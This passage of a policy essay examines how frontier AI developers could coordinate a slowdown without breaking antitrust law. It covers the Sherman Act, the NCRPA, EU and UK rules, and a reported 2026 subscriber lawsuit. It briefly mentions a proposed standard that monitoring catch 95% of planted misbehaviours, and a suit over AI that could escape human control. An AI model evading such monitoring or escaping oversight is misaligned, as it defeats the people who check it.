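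The other way to check is by spying. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries watch each other's projects and hold back because a rival might disable any that went too far. For this to work, a project's security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival state to see in. Frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects fairly visible, but that could change. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. Relying on spying also conflicts with protecting model weights better, because the more closely each side guards its projects, the less the other can learn about them without inspectors.

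Until inspection improves, rival states would do better to choose promises that take a long time to break. A developer could break a 60-day waiting period in an afternoon, but breaking a promise not to build a large data centre would take many months. Even an inspector with a 30% chance of noticing the construction each month would have several chances before anyone could use the centre.

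## Staying within competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and slowing down together is one way of not competing. Developers that agree on a common waiting period and let inspectors check it may therefore be creating good evidence of an illegal agreement. The legal risk varies greatly among the five routes, and it often depends more on whether a company made its decision alone than on what it decided to do.

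### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. As Felstead explains, these are typically agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A defendant is much more likely to win under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of standard can decide the case.

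That choice often depends on whether the restriction serves legitimate joint work. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* distinguishes "naked" restraints, which have no such purpose, from "ancillary" ones, which support a real collaboration. Suppose two developers build a shared test of how well models attack computer networks, and agree not to publish the questions for 90 days. The restriction protects the test, so a court would probably weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. If the same developers only agreed to stop training for 90 days, there would be no joint work for the restriction to support.

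Good motives rarely make a naked restraint of trade lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification, however compelling, would save an agreement that a court classed as a naked limit on output. Developers could reply that courts have sometimes declined to condemn an arrangement outright because it was unfamiliar or because a product couldn't exist without it. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play each other. But AI companies routinely release models without a joint pause, so they would have to argue that their arrangement is unfamiliar.

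The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the DOJ can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a private plaintiff that wins normally receives three times its losses. Developers could therefore still be sued over an agreement that federal officials support.

Mergers come under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits a company from buying another company, or shares in it, if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large deal must notify both federal agencies, wait for their review and keep competing in the meantime. The agencies can extend the review with a "second request" for documents. National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes that states can also sue to block a merger, and that several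 have recently disagreed with federal decisions.

### How the law treats each route

| Route | Legal risk | Main reason | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the leader | High if the helper agrees with the leader to stop competing | The agreement removes a competitor's products | The helper decides alone to stop, and its contract to assist leaves it free to return |
| Merge | High for two frontier developers | The merger would leave very few competitors | A joint venture limited to safety research, or a project created by law |
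| Share safety work | Low for flaws, incidents and test methods; higher for unreleased models | Rivals could learn each other's plans and compete less | An outside body that passes on only safety findings |
| Slow down | Very high under a contract between rivals | The contract limits output | Separate decisions, or a legal requirement |
| Share the gains | High if rivals pool profits; low for gifts to the public | Companies compete less for profits they have to split | Each company makes its own public pledge |

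Felstead notes that a company that simply stopped competing might be acting alone, which section 1 allows. But OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise also commits it to helping another project, which would presumably have to consent. Once the two settled terms, a court might see an agreement to take OpenAI's products off the market. Leaving OpenAI free to return would reduce that risk.

Sharing safety work could also lead to agreements that courts condemn outright. Felstead gives the example of two laboratories that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research. In another, one laboratory takes business customers and the other takes consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Safety testing requires neither agreement, so developers can easily leave them out. Disclosing sensitive information is harder to avoid, because a company that tests a rival's unreleased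 model may learn roughly how good it is and when it will be ready. This is another reason to keep testers away from their own company's product staff.

Regulators reviewing a merger begin with market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Under the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If three developers had shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the index would start at 3,450. A merger of the two smaller ones would raise it by 1,750 points, to 5,200. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but they would start at a serious disadvantage.

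Developers that want to merge might argue that one of them would otherwise collapse. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* describes this "failing firm" defence as demanding. The company must face a grave probability of failure, have little prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and have searched properly for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. A developer that loses billions of dollars but can still raise money would probably not qualify.

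*Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) is an awkward precedent for sharing profits. Two newspapers in Tucson had fixed prices and divided their combined profits by a set formula, and the Supreme Court objected that pooling profits reduced their incentive to compete. A profit-sharing agreement between AI developers would be meant to reduce that same incentive. Congress responded in 1970 by exempting some newspaper partnerships, so developers that want to pool profits may need a legal exemption too. Separate pledges to the public are much safer. A pledge that takes effect only when every competitor signs, as Bova and colleagues suggest, looks more like an agreement, but an agreement to give money away would be easier to defend.

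### What the cooperative research statute protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) already gives joint research some protection. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it worried that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the venture has notified the DOJ and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. A venture that wins can sometimes recover its legal costs.

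Suppose two developers' joint project delays an upgrade by two months, and the delay costs ten million subscribers $3 each per month. The subscribers lose $60 million in total. Without the NCRPA's protection, the developers could owe three times that, or $180 million, and a court could make either developer pay all of it.

Felstead thinks that the NCRPA would probably cover developers that design attacks on models together or exchange technical benchmarks. It leaves other things exposed:

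- agreements to divide a market or restrict the sale and distribution of products
- exchanges of prices, costs or marketing plans that the research doesn't reasonably require
- cooperation without a contract, because the rule-of-reason protection applies to people making or performing one

A joint pause probably falls outside the protection. Even a project within it can lose under the rule of reason.

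The NCRPA also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found, might not qualify if those three companies controlled it. Even if it qualified, the Act would not protect the companies' own conduct at its meetings.

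Felstead proposes amending the NCRPA to cover some pauses. A protected pause would need a specific safety trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and a process that was transparent, limited in time and open to review. These conditions would exclude a general agreement to slow down, so the amendment suits a coordinated pause better than a pacing agreement.

He also supports a separate exemption for safety information, modelled on a 2015 law that exempted exchanges about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would clearly cover a warning about a dangerous model, but probably not a halt in training, since that is neither information nor assistance.

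### The lawsuit against the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

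The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. They cite the favourable responses that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave to Amodei's essay on the day he published it, and the July statement in which employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs object to collective restraint replacing each company's own decision, but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

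To win, the subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed on something. The agreement can be unwritten, but rivals can also behave alike without having made one. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. The executives' public endorsements of a slower pace, made within hours of one another, help the subscribers, but endorsing an essay isn't the same as promising to act on it. The executives named no common limit or date, and the companies' later delays came at different times and for different stated reasons. Private messages could be much stronger evidence than the public posts, and the subscribers may be able to obtain them if the case goes far enough.

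They also have to show that subscribers lost something. They would have to show this even if the court condemned the alleged agreement outright, which would spare them from proving harm to the whole market. That means showing which better model subscribers would have had, and when. Frequent releases in October and November, after the alleged agreement, will make this harder. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but for safety reasons of its own.

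SpaceXAI has tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. As of early December, this was the latest known ruling, and the case was still only a proposed class action. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

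Other plaintiffs want the opposite. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The defendants include Meta and all four companies from the subscribers' lawsuit. If the nonprofits won, the companies would stop under a court order, which is much safer under competition law than agreeing among themselves to stop.

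### Guidance withdrawn and not yet replaced

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines from 2000 in which the DOJ and the FTC explained how they judged cooperation between competitors. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

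The agencies withdrew the guidelines that month, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Frontier developers lost less than smaller companies, because a collaboration among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have been too large to qualify for either safety zone. But they did lose an official explanation of when the agencies would weigh a restriction's effects instead of condemning it outright.

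According to AI Central, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May. One submission recommended a safety zone for research collaborations with up to 25% of a market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress on 1 July. The inquiry had produced no known replacement by early December.

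The DOJ has also considered guidance specifically on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, offered in September to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. He referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement on AI could cover jailbreaks, incidents and defences. Extending it to release dates or the pace of development would be much harder, because the 2014 statement did not cover competitive plans of that kind.

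Developers can describe a proposed collaboration to the DOJ and request a business review letter without waiting for new guidelines. The DOJ can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suspects that laboratories haven't asked because they fear a refusal to answer, which would leave them more uncertain and might invite an investigation. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs could still sue. A sensible first request would cover something narrow, such as a plan to exchange incident reports within a day, so that the DOJ could approve it without taking a position on slowing down development.

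### Whether developers need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between laboratories or at least enabled them. He thought the government wouldn't have to attend but would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman welcomed consistent federal requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

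The two men could both be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much legally riskier. A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily protect such an agreement, and a federal agency's promise not to sue wouldn't stop subscribers or states from suing. Lasting protection would probably have to come from Congress.

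Current and former officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, compared regulation combined with an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security is already legal. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend competition law to form a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in *Washington Monthly*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that developers should hold structured safety talks without one until Washington offers better leadership.

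The case against an exemption is strongest where the companies would write the limits themselves, because customers couldn't easily tell whether a limit was meant for safety or profit. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of competition experts' views, one contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One also objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, because the agencies lack the expertise and might soon have to consider many other social goals.

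Still, the sceptics haven't shown that existing law leaves room for a useful joint pause. Kanter's argument works well for exchanging test results, but a developer that fears losing its lead needs to know that its rivals will stop too. If a pause is ever necessary, Felstead's narrow amendment would be better than a broad exemption or an agreement made in the hope that a court will excuse it.

Amodei's preference for regulation would avoid much of the problem. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a critical article in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article in Hot Air, relays his November proposal that the government be able to block a model's training or release if the risk is unacceptable. Companies that obeyed such a law wouldn't need an agreement with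 one another. Critics object that compliance costs would still favour large companies, so legislators would have to set the thresholds carefully.

### Europe and Britain

An agreement that is safe in the United States could still break European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition there, even if the companies are based elsewhere. It allows an agreement that promotes economic or technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, generally when the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%.

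Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $7 billion for OpenAI at its present size. Private claims can cost more. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their negotiations over its price. By the middle of 2026, sellers had reportedly claimed more than €10 billion in damages.

European officials have given developers little reason to expect special treatment. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top competition enforcer said competition in AI reduces risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official said at the time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

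Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition and similar grounds for allowing an agreement. In 2023 the British competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors and offered informal advice on specific proposals. It could offer similar guidance and advice on AI safety agreements.

### Rewriting a promise to delay training

Suppose three frontier developers want to sign the statement "We will all delay training until March". Each company would give up its freedom to train in return for the others doing the same, and the statement includes no reference to joint work that the delay would support. It would give a plaintiff very clear evidence against them. The developers could pursue the same delay in three other ways.

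| Version | Possible wording | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint promise | "We will all delay training until March." | Very high |
| Separate commitments | "We will not start pretraining our next model before 1 March. We alone will decide whether to change this." | Low if each company really decides alone |
| Government-convened standard | "Before pretraining a frontier model, a developer should show that its monitoring catches 95% of planted misbehaviours." | Moderate, and lower if the process is open |
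| Statutory duty | "No developer may start pretraining a frontier model before 1 March or before passing the required tests." | None from obeying it |

If developers make separate commitments, each should write its own statement, avoid sharing drafts with its rivals and record its own safety reasons for the delay. It shouldn't add "if the others do the same", because that would invite them to agree. If all three announced the same date, 1 March, an hour after a joint call, a court might infer an agreement from the timing. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is close to the legally safe version, because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. However, including the condition would have reassured each developer that it wouldn't be waiting alone.

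A government-convened standard replaces the common date with a test. An agency would publish a draft, invite smaller developers and customers to comment, and keep records of the meetings. Each company would then decide when it was ready to take the test, so one might start in January and another in April. The presence of officials wouldn't by itself make the arrangement legal. If the companies privately agreed that nobody would take the test before March, they would raise the same legal problem as the common date. Felstead mentions a stronger option in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and may give companies that follow them a legal defence.

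A statute carries the least risk and binds developers that would never have signed an agreement, including Meta. Companies can campaign for one together, because American law generally protects joint requests to government even when the result would reduce competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers who sued in September don't object to such campaigning. But it is December and President Trump opposes a slowdown, so Congress is very unlikely to act before March. If the developers want a delay this winter, each will have to choose it alone while they ask Congress for a rule to cover the next delay.
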